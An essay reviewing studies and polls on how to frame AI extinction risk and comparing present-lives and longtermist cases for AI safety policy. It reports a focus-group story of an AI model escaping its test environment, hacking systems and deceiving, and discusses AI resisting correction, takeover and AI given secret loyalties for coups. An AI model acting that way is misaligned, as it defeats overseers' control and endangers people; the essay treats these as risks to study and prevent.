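Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI itself in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time, from a set of 18 on six themes, and asked which were the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children. Extinction came last, behind weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health. It ranked last or second-to-last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

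This method only ranks messages against each other, so the lowest-ranked theme might still persuade many people. Participants also didn't have to sign a petition or call a politician. The ranking is still evidence against Alexander's advice. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of their own death. If so, "you and everyone you know" could put people off because it is personal. They did not test this explanation, and they mention a possible counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which influenced public opinion by showing a nuclear war. They think the film worked because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War.

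A real incident may make AI catastrophe seem more plausible. For *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the research firm Engagious played scripts about AI risk to focus groups of conservatives and liberals in July and August 2026. The first script included warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which convinced liberals fairly well but did not convince conservatives. The second replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that escaped from its closed test environment, hacked other systems and acted deceptively. Catastrophe then seemed much more plausible to both groups.

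Engagious also changed other parts of the script and did not assign people to the two versions at random, so the story may not explain all of the improvement. The firm recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then telling the story, and then turning to future catastrophes. But people in the first round supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so the choice between the two framings may hardly matter to an advocate who wants only those policies.

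Engagious also tested a script in favour of rapid AI development, and participants did not believe many of its promises about health and longevity. Those promises are central to the argument that, if only people alive today count, AI should be developed quickly.

#### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to test the common complaint that talk of existential risk draws attention away from the harms AI causes now. Some participants read five news headlines and summaries about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

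The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

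A few headlines about extinction do not seem to make readers care less about biased software or lost jobs. But a parliament has limited time for AI, so debating extinction could still take time from a law against biased hiring software, even if members cared about both.

#### The missing comparison

None of these studies directly compares the two framings. Hoes and Gilardi compared extinction with immediate harms, Trippenbach and colleagues compared it with jobs and children, and Rethink Priorities compared different causes and movements. To settle the advocates' argument, researchers would have to give randomly assigned groups the same facts about AI and the same request. One group would read that their families could die, another that their grandchildren might never be born, and a third that humanity could lose millions of years of its future. No published experiment seems to have done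 this for AI. Schubert's team reminded people of humanity's long future, but measured their moral judgments, not their willingness to act.

### What polls on extinction show

In an October 2025 Yahoo News and YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, reported by SmarterArticles, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, although Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others.

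These answers may express worry more than a belief about probability. The median American in Coleman's survey put the chance of extinction from any cause this century at 5%, which is hard to reconcile with a majority who think extinction from AI alone is likely.

People can also agree with a warning for different reasons. In an earlier American survey, 59% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, according to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. Someone worried about a grandchild and someone worried about the loss of 10¹⁶ future lives would both count towards that 59%. The reasons for disagreeing are clearer. Many thought other threats were more urgent, and 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Neither objection is about future generations, so a better argument for longtermism would probably not have changed their minds.

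### The public, parents and older people

For the general public, the best evidence favours starting with harms that people can already see, but it does not show which framing of extinction to present afterwards. Longer discussion may change more minds than a slogan. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the Harvard survey, covered 89 people at an event about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Their median estimate of existential risk rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. But the attendees had chosen to come, and no comparison group heard a different argument.

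Parents' concern for their children can be about present harms as well as the future. The messages about children in Trippenbach's test were about children's safety today, and they did well even among people without children. In a separate five-country survey that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, 69% of parents were worried about their children having a romantic relationship with an AI, a worry that doesn't require any thought about extinction.

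The closest test of an appeal to a child's future concerns climate change. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual report, an AI-written letter from an unnamed person in the future, or an AI-written letter that seemed to come from their own future child. Both kinds of letter made parents feel more empathy for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on their support for climate policies or on their donations. A similar letter about AI might achieve more, because opinions about AI may be less settled, but advocates should not assume that parents who feel more empathy will act on it.

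People over 65 with adult children responded most strongly to the messages about children and jobs, which suggests that messages about grandchildren may persuade them too. In Rethink Priorities' studies, older people liked longtermism less than younger people did, though few participants were very old or very young.

Older people view AI less negatively than younger people, but that does not mean they want it sooner, even though they have less time to wait for a cure for ageing. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), 32% of over-65s were negative about AI in February and March, compared with 53% of adults under 30. YouGov (2026) found that only 18% of Americans aged 45 or over thought AI was advancing at about the right pace, compared with 28% of younger adults, and majorities of every age group thought it was moving too fast.

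### Officials, AI researchers and donors

Much less is known about what persuades decision-makers, because none of the message tests included legislators or civil servants. The cost-benefit case presumably suits civil servants who already have to apply that test. Elected politicians may care more about what voters are asking for, which is partly why Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilize the public over jobs and children.

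AI researchers often object to vagueness. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part in a survey because it asked about human extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. Emphasizing harm to living people rather than future ones would not address his objection. In interviews with about 100 AI experts in 2022, machine-learning researchers preferred technical material by people in their own field to philosophical writing. An experiment in which a model deceives its developers would probably interest them more than either framing.

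Open Philanthropy's *Rethink Priorities Effective Altruism Brand Strategy Research* records a grant of $88,240 to test how the public responds to different ways of presenting effective altruism and longtermism. The funder, since renamed Coefficient Giving, made the grant under the heading "Global Catastrophic Risks", a name that people can accept whether they worry more about those alive today or about humanity's future.

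Little is known about which argument persuades donors. Opinion is divided even within effective altruism. A survey of about 250 people active in the movement found only lukewarm support for longtermism, which surprised those who ran it. An adviser who assumes that every donor in the movement wants to hear about the far future will often be wrong.

### Critics who see neglect of present injustice

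Some critics think that talk of saving humanity lets the powerful ignore the people AI already harms. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to such critics, quotes a *Nature* editorial that told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" and a *Washington Post* article that called the danger "purely hypothetical".

Moving from the long-future view to the present-lives view answers part of this criticism. An AI catastrophe would kill poor people as well as rich ones, and the present-lives view doesn't require anyone to rank a hungry child below people who might live a million years from now. Alexander gave this as one reason for his approach.

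But much of the distrust has little to do with future generations. Hoes and Gilardi mention critics who think that stories about extinction serve technology companies' interests. MacAskill noticed that his book on longtermism drew more complaints about billionaires and utilitarianism than about longtermism itself. He also noticed that many people hated the idea of AI risk, which they associated with "tech bros" and doomsday cults. He thinks that talking only about AI killing everyone, and not about the far future, could make the hostility worse.

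A woman who lost a job offer because of biased hiring software might listen to an advocate who warns about AI catastrophe and also supports a law against such software. She would have good reason to doubt one who mentions her case only to start talking about extinction. We can only guess whether critics like her would be persuaded, because none of the experiments recruited them as a group.

### Whether advocates may argue from present deaths alone

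Some advocates care mainly about the distant future but talk in public only about people now alive. In the discussion under *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, Lifland told Alexander that this felt "intellectually dishonest to some extent". Lifland doubted that present deaths alone make AI risk a top priority. Lifland thought honesty mattered most towards people who might spend their careers on the problem, and was less sure about donors and policymakers.

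Alexander wrote that what longtermism he had rested on the feeling that human extinction would be "extra bad, even compared to many billions of deaths". Lifland answered that Alexander's original post had left this out, and that including it would make the argument less dishonest. In the same discussion, a writer for the careers charity 80,000 Hours suggested opening with the near-term danger and mentioning the long-term future a few steps later. Rethink Priorities says its tests should help advocates explain their beliefs clearly, not disguise them.

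An advocate can honestly give someone a reason other than their own, as long as it is true and supports what they are asking for. A doctor worried about a smoker's lungs can also mention the price of cigarettes. The danger to living people is a good enough reason to require companies to test powerful systems before releasing them, but it may not be a good enough reason to give $1,000 to AI safety instead of buying mosquito nets. A donor who heard only about deaths among people alive today could fairly feel cheated on learning that the advocate's own calculation depended on 10¹⁶ future lives.

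Likewise, an advocate who wants to delay AI by thirty years for the sake of humanity's future should not tell an 80-year-old that the delay is for her benefit. Nanda would have less to disclose, because he gives living people priority and thinks the risk to them is high.

Secrecy would also be hard to maintain because longtermists publish their arguments. A senator who backed a testing law to protect voters could easily find an essay about filling the galaxy with people, and might then wonder what else the law's supporters wanted.

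Advocates may lose very little by being candid. Someone who shares Alexander's feeling can say that AI might kill everyone now alive and that the end of humanity would be an even greater loss. This adds only one sentence and doesn't require an estimate of how many people might live in the future. Americans in Coleman's surveys rated reasons of this kind highly.

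## Whether the two views support the same AI safety work

An advocate's choice of argument matters much less if both views support the same laws and budgets. Shulman and Thornley argue that they nearly do, because a government that spent only what its citizens' own interests justify would reduce existential risk almost as much as one that treated the loss of future generations as an overwhelming tragedy.

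### Why a policy for living citizens might be enough

The best ways of protecting humanity's future also save living people at low cost. Research that stops AI from killing everyone protects people alive today as well as their descendants, so a government that cares only about people alive today has reason to fund it. A government that also cared about future generations would fund less effective measures too. But Shulman and Thornley expect the extra money to achieve little, because the most effective measures would already be in place.

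Each safety measure also reduces the benefit of adding another. Shulman and Thornley imagine a 10% chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Paying biologists to do safer research would halve the chance of an outbreak, and a network that checks rivers and sewage for new pathogens would halve the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe. Either measure alone lowers the risk from 1% to 0.5%. Adding the other lowers it only to 0.25%, half the reduction it would have achieved alone. Returns therefore fall as measures are added, but how quickly they fall also depends on what each measure costs.

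Shulman and Thornley add that the best-known argument for longtermism "overshoots". If 10¹⁶ people could live in the future, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion saves ten million lives in expectation. At $10 million per life, that is worth $100 trillion, more than three times the yearly GDP of the United States. Voters would not keep a government in office if it reasoned this way, because it might pay scientists large salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous technologies, build underground colonies whose residents could never leave, and cut pensions, medical care and parks to fund these projects.

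Ord disagreed when Shulman and Thornley posted the argument online in March 2023. He pointed out that many moral views treat ending humanity as especially bad without adding up future lives. Someone might see humanity as a partnership of 10,000 generations and not want their own generation to break it. He also argued that believing people matter equally whenever they live does not commit anyone to extreme sacrifices. A taxpayer can think a child in Malawi matters as much as her own child without thinking the government may take most of her income to save such children.

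Ord's own proposal was moderate. He wanted the world to spend at least a hundred times as much as it did on reducing existential risks, which would be more than it spends on ice cream. In the longer term, he wanted it to spend perhaps 1% of world output. He thought this was close to the $400 billion package, which is less than 2% of one year's American GDP.

The two authors answered that they had meant only the argument from the size of the future, and agreed that other longtermist arguments need not lead to excessive spending. But a finance ministry can't use those other arguments to decide how much spending is enough. Not wanting to break the chain of generations is a reason to spend more, but it doesn't determine how much risk $1 billion must remove to be worth spending. The two authors also noted that the $400 billion was for ten years. That is about 0.14% of American GDP a year, so Ord's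 longer-term target is about seven times as high. Ord is right that caring about humanity's future need not lead to extreme policies, but governments still need a limit on spending, which cost-benefit analysis provides.

### Refuges and what citizens would pay for moral aims

A *refuge* is a large, well-stocked shelter whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilization. Suppose one holds 1,000 people, and there is a one-in-1,000 chance this decade of a pandemic that kills everyone outside. The refuge then saves one life in expectation, worth about $14 million at the US government's official value per life, which would barely cover the cost of construction. But if the occupants have an even chance of rebuilding civilization, the refuge also saves 0.05% of humanity's future in expectation, or five trillion lives if that future holds 10¹⁶. A refuge would help much less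 against an AI takeover, because a system that could defeat the world's armies could probably find it.

Shulman and Thornley think citizens might pay for refuges anyway, because people care about things that do not benefit them, such as wilderness they will never visit. Some legal scholars argue that cost-benefit analysis should include what people would pay for such moral aims. Shulman and Thornley call this amount *altruistic willingness to pay*. The US Department of Justice used the idea when it assessed a rule on access for disabled people. It considered what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do, and noted that even a few pennies each would justify the cost.

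If 330 million Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year to protect humanity's long-term prospects, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges and similar projects. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to persuade people to pay more. But they also want longtermists to promise not to push governments to spend more than citizens' interests and moral aims together justify. Otherwise, people may fear that longtermists in power would sacrifice the present generation, and may refuse to work with them even on measures that would help everyone.

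It is hard to find out what people would really pay. In one of Coleman's surveys, the median American wanted 11% of the world's income spent on reducing extinction risk, and a government that followed that answer would overspend as badly as any longtermist. Counting people's moral aims also changes what the convergence argument shows, because a budget that includes refuges then rests partly on living people's wish for humanity to continue, and not only on harm to them.

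### Eight measures compared

The table shows how much each view supports eight kinds of work, assuming that safe superintelligence would greatly lengthen lives and that humanity would have a long and good future if it survived.

| Measure | Present-lives view | Long-future view |
|---|---|---|
| Research on making AI do what people intend | Strongly for | Very strongly for |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Strongly for | Strongly for, with a stricter pass mark |
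| Defences against pandemics | Strongly for | Strongly for, especially against the deadliest |
| A short pause before release | Usually for | Strongly for, and often for a longer one |
| A delay of decades | Usually against | Often for |
| Refuges | Barely for | Strongly for |
| Preventing permanent dictatorship | Strongly for | Very strongly for |
| Improving the future if humanity survives | Weakly for, sometimes against | Perhaps as important as survival |

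Both views favor measures that make a catastrophe less likely and require little sacrifice. They differ on long delays, on measures that would save only a few people, and on futures that would suit people alive today but fall far short of what humanity could achieve.

### Research, testing and pandemics

Both views support alignment research, but they can favor different kinds. *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, describes several approaches. Developers can try to make a system *corrigible*, meaning that it lets people correct it. They can also try to control it so tightly that it cannot do harm even if it tries, or to give it good values of its own.

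A system that stays under human control may be safe enough for people alive today. The long-future view gives a further reason to care about the system's values, because they affect what happens if control fails. Suppose an AI takes over without violence, leaves people a flourishing Earth, and keeps the rest of the galaxy for itself. Everyone now alive is equally well off whether it fills the galaxy with happy minds or with paperclips, but on the long-future view almost all the value at stake depends on that choice. Keeping a system under control can also conflict with giving it good values, since a system with firm moral views might resist correction. Forethought expects companies to prefer predictable systems that do not take controversial positions.

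Companies also test whether their systems could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Both views favor such tests because they cost little compared with building the system. Bostrom points out that the value of the tests depends on whether the people in charge are willing to act on the results. But the two views would disagree about how low the risk must be for a system to pass. In the timing examples with a 20% starting risk, living people gain most from a launch at a risk of almost 19%, while humanity has the best chance of surviving if the launch waits until the risk is 0.9%.

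Defences against pandemics are justified by almost any standard, because they also work against ordinary outbreaks. The United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, but Shulman and Thornley think much of that spending does little against the most extreme threats. Someone with the present-lives view might first prepare for another Covid, while someone with the long-future view might first prepare for a pathogen that could kill everybody.

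The views differ more over nuclear war, which could kill billions but would probably leave survivors who could rebuild. Shulman and Thornley accept that a longtermist government with the same total budget would move some money from nuclear risks to AI and pandemics. Forethought gives a reason not to move too much: a war that killed billions could destroy today's democracies and leave a less trusting and cooperative world, which could make the future worse even if humanity recovered. If so, the two views are closer on nuclear war than its low chance of causing extinction suggests.

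### Short pauses and long delays

In Bostrom's models, a pause of a few months or years once a superintelligent system exists is usually good for living people, and the long-future view supports a pause at least as long. How the pause comes about matters on both views. Bostrom thinks it is safest if the leading company uses up its lead taking extra precautions, because the pause then ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he says any lead a company has now is only a few months.

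A government could impose a longer pause, but if it exempted its armed forces, the work might move into secret military projects. An international ban could prevent that, but it might become permanent or need a dangerously powerful body to enforce it. Researchers might also keep improving chips and algorithms during any pause, so that AI advanced suddenly when the pause ended. Forethought is more hopeful about agreements to slow down, because neither American nor Chinese leaders would want an economy that doubled every six months and threatened their own position.

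The case for a delay of decades depends on which view one holds. At today's death rate, about 1.8 billion people would die during the 29-year wait that gave humanity its best chance of survival in the earlier example. If only living people count, that is usually too many deaths to justify the wait. On the long-future view, the wait is worthwhile as long as it keeps making AI safer and no other disaster is likely in the meantime.

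### Preventing permanent dictatorship

Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials who would obey them. If AI systems replaced those people, nobody would be left to refuse an order. In an analysis discussed by Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that leaders could make AI systems loyal to themselves rather than to the state, that someone could give the systems secret loyalties, and that a small group could have sole access to the most powerful systems. Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers, test it for hidden loyalties, and require it to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup.

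Living people have plenty of reason to want such safeguards. The long-future view gives a further reason, which is that a dictatorship with AI might never end. The views could differ about a ruler who made everyone now alive rich and healthy but fixed the laws for all time.

Some measures protect the future while barely burdening people alive today. Forethought suggests that major new laws and institutions should expire after, say, twenty years unless renewed, particularly where nobody yet knows the right answer, as with ownership of distant stars. Several countries founded Intelsat, the first worldwide satellite network, under interim agreements, and the temporary terms helped persuade countries to join. They began negotiating permanent agreements five years later. The present-lives view gives people little reason to demand an expiry date in a treaty about other solar systems, though more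 reason to demand one than to oppose it.

### Futures that are safe but poor

Avoiding extinction and dictatorship does not guarantee a good future. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays for Forethought, compares work on survival with work on how well things go afterwards. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century, but the future it then gets is only 10% as good as the best it could realistically achieve. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would gain

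20% × 10% = 2% of the value of the best future.

Making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would gain

80% × 90% = 72%,

which is 36 times as much. Improving the surviving future from 10% to just 12.5% of the best would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

This comparison matters little on the present-lives view. A future only 10% as good as the best might still free everyone now alive from poverty, disease and ageing, so they would have little more to gain from a better one. A 20% chance of catastrophe would matter far more to them.

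MacAskill also argues that a world that needs saving is probably in poor shape. Suppose we are equally likely to live in a well-run world, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future 19% as good as the best possible, or a badly run one, with a 38% risk and a future 1% as good as the best possible. If somebody prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that we live in the badly run world. The future they saved is then on average 1.9% as good as the best possible, down from the 10% we would have expected before learning of the catastrophe. Saving humanity is therefore about a fifth as valuable for the long-run future as it first seemed, but it still saves eight billion living people.

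People also have much less self-interested reason to fund this kind of work. MacAskill says Americans would in principle pay large sums to avoid a deadly catastrophe, but doubts they would pay similar sums for most efforts to improve the distant future. Avoiding authoritarian rule is an exception.

The interests of people alive today may sometimes conflict with those of future beings. Forethought expects almost all future beings to be digital, so decisions about their rights could affect most of the lives ever lived. But a company that owns a million AI workers would lose money if those workers owned themselves. Giving AI systems too many rights too early could also make people more likely to lose control of them, which would be bad on both views.

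MacAskill guesses that work on improving the future is 10 to 100 times as neglected as work on survival, but also 10 to 100 times as hard to make progress on. He claims only that the two deserve roughly similar priority. Even that claim limits the convergence argument, because Shulman and Thornley compare policies by how much they reduce existential risk. Two policies can reduce that risk equally and still lead to futures of very different quality.

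### What larger budgets and short timelines change

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments still have many cheap ways to reduce the danger of an AI catastrophe, partly because so little money goes to preventing one. But their figure of less than $100 million a year relies on an estimate for 2020, and donors alone now expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026.

Suppose each doubling of the AI safety budget lowers the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.05 percentage points. On the cautious assumptions in Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit analysis, each reduction is worth about $260 billion to Americans already alive. That justifies raising the budget from $18.5 billion to $37 billion a year, which costs $185 billion over the decade, but not doubling it again, which costs another $370 billion. A longtermist government might keep raising the budget to 1% of GDP, or $290 billion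 a year.

| Starting budget | Cut in risk at $37 billion a year | Cut in risk at $290 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million a year | 0.43 points | 0.58 points |
| $1.8 billion a year | 0.22 points | 0.37 points |

From the lower starting point, a policy based on living citizens' interests achieves about three-quarters of what the longtermist policy would. From the higher one, it achieves 60%, which is most of the benefit but not "almost as much". For the "almost as much" conclusion to hold, returns would have to fall faster than in this example, or other countries would have to share the cost so that more measures passed the test.

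Short timelines bring the two views closer on what to fund. If superintelligence arrives within ten years, most people alive today will still be alive to benefit from safety work. Slower projects lose much of their appeal, even on the long-future view. For example, a refuge that takes ten years to build can't protect anyone from a pathogen released five years from now. MacAskill says that the more neglected kinds of work on improving the future look comparatively better if AGI is at least three years away, because a new field takes years to produce results. If timelines are short, both views favor spending the next dollar on alignment research, testing, or preventing a coup.

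But short timelines also make the disagreement about delay more urgent. Suppose a company has a superintelligent system ready, and a three-month pause would let it fix a known fault. About 15 million people would die of other causes during those months, but if the fix lowered the risk of extinction by even one percentage point, it would save 80 million living people in expectation, so both views favor the pause. If the remaining risk is 5% and another ten years of work would reduce it to 2%, the present-lives view will usually favor releasing the system, while the long-future view will usually favor waiting.
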